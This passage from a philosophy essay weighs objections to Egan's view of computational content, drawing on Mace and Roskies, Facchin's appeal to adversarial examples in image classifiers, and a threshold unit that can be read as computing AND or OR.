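All three solutions assume that scientists can identify a circuit's vehicles without relying on specific content. Mace and Roskies deny this. They write that vehicles "do not come pre-packaged" and that neuroscientists have to find them in confusing electrical signals. Experimenters provisionally assume that some activity represents a variable, such as the appearance of a cue, and propose what the brain computes from it. They then revise their choice of activity, content and computation as results come in. They may switch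 from how often a cell fires to the timing of its impulses, or from one cell to a population.

Mace and Roskies grant that a finished theory might describe all of this in purely causal language. They still think Egan can't leave content out of the theory, because scientists rely on it to find the structures she regards as real. They expect her position to collapse into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and content.

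Egan replies that using content to discover a vehicle doesn't make the content essential to the vehicle. On this point she is surely right, because evidence about how we find a thing doesn't settle what makes it the thing it is. Astronomers found Neptune by studying irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune would be the same planet if Uranus had never existed.

A point about discovery would matter more if content were still needed to fix the function once all the causal facts were known. Suppose a cell fires slowly when there is no edge, faster when there is a faint edge, and fastest when there is a sharp one. A scientist studying how animals detect any edge at all will group the two faster rates together, while one studying how they detect sharp edges will group the two slower ones. Both groupings correspond to real differences in what the cell responds to, so the causal facts don't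 favour either.

A commenter on Egan's summary raised a similar problem, asking how a theorist can select the relevant correlations without already interpreting the cell. Egan answered that the theorist starts from an ability that needs explaining, and that relevance is partly pragmatic. She added, as in her reply to Peacocke, that even when an ability is described in terms of content, its explanation need not mention content.

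This answers the charge that her theory contains specific content. It doesn't fully answer the charge of instability, because the scientist's interests now influence the choice of grouping as well as the gloss. Egan's best response is probably that both groupings are real whether or not anyone studies them, and that interests only determine which one appears in a particular theory. She can then remain a realist about vehicles but has to give up the idea that a cell has just one set of them.

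Facchin argues from artificial networks that science needs specific content for more than discovery. His examples are image classifiers, which assign a probability to each label on a list. A change too slight for people to notice, sometimes to a single pixel, can make a network confidently misclassify an image it had classified correctly. An image that fools one network often fools others in the same way, even ones with different weights and architectures. Facchin concludes that mathematical contents can't explain these shared mistakes, because those contents differ between networks that make the same mistakes.

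Facchin describes two attempts at a better explanation. Zhou and Firestone found that people shown altered images could guess a network's labels more often than chance. They suggested that networks fail to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A plush tiger, for example, looks like a tiger but doesn't appear to be one. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on features that usually go with the right label but that a small alteration can disrupt. Facchin thinks both explanations involve specific content.

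The second explanation seems to fit Egan's account well enough. In photographs, certain patterns of pixels usually go with cats, and her ecological component has room for such regularities. Facchin doubts that this component can help, because the mistakes carry over between networks trained on different images. But two sets of cat photographs can have a regularity in common even if they contain none of the same images.

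Even if Facchin is right about the mistakes, they have no bearing on which function a classifier computes. He says we know the function in advance, because engineers build classifiers to compute it. His argument would show that specific content helps to explain why a network fails, which is a problem for Egan's claim that such content is a gloss, but it wouldn't show that specific content determines whether a circuit computes AND or OR.

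### Back to the threshold unit

The threshold unit with a bias of −1.5, which turns on only when both inputs are on, raises the same problem for Egan as gate S does. She could say that this description fully specifies the unit's behaviour. That is true, but we can still say that the unit computes AND, if on counts as 1, or OR, if off counts as 1.

On the structural solution, the unit performs one computation that both names describe, and it would still perform that computation if training raised the bias to −0.5. But Egan's theory includes vehicles as well as functions, so she can add that the vehicles would change roles. Turning the unit on would take one active input instead of two, whatever "on" stands for.

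If surroundings count, we have to ask what the unit is connected to. Suppose we keep the original bias and put the unit between two pressure sensors and a motor. If pressure turns the inputs on and the motor runs when the unit is on, the motor runs only when there is pressure on both sensors, and the unit computes AND. If pressure turns the inputs off and the motor runs when the unit is off, the motor runs when there is pressure on at least one sensor, and the unit computes OR. But even if sensors and a motor settled the labels at the ends of a network, we would need a further rule to assign labels to the units in the middle.

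If the function a unit computes depends on the explanation being given, two researchers could give different answers about the same unit. One who wanted to know when it turns on would say that the first input AND the second have to be on. Another who wanted to know when it stays off would say that the first input OR the second has to be off.
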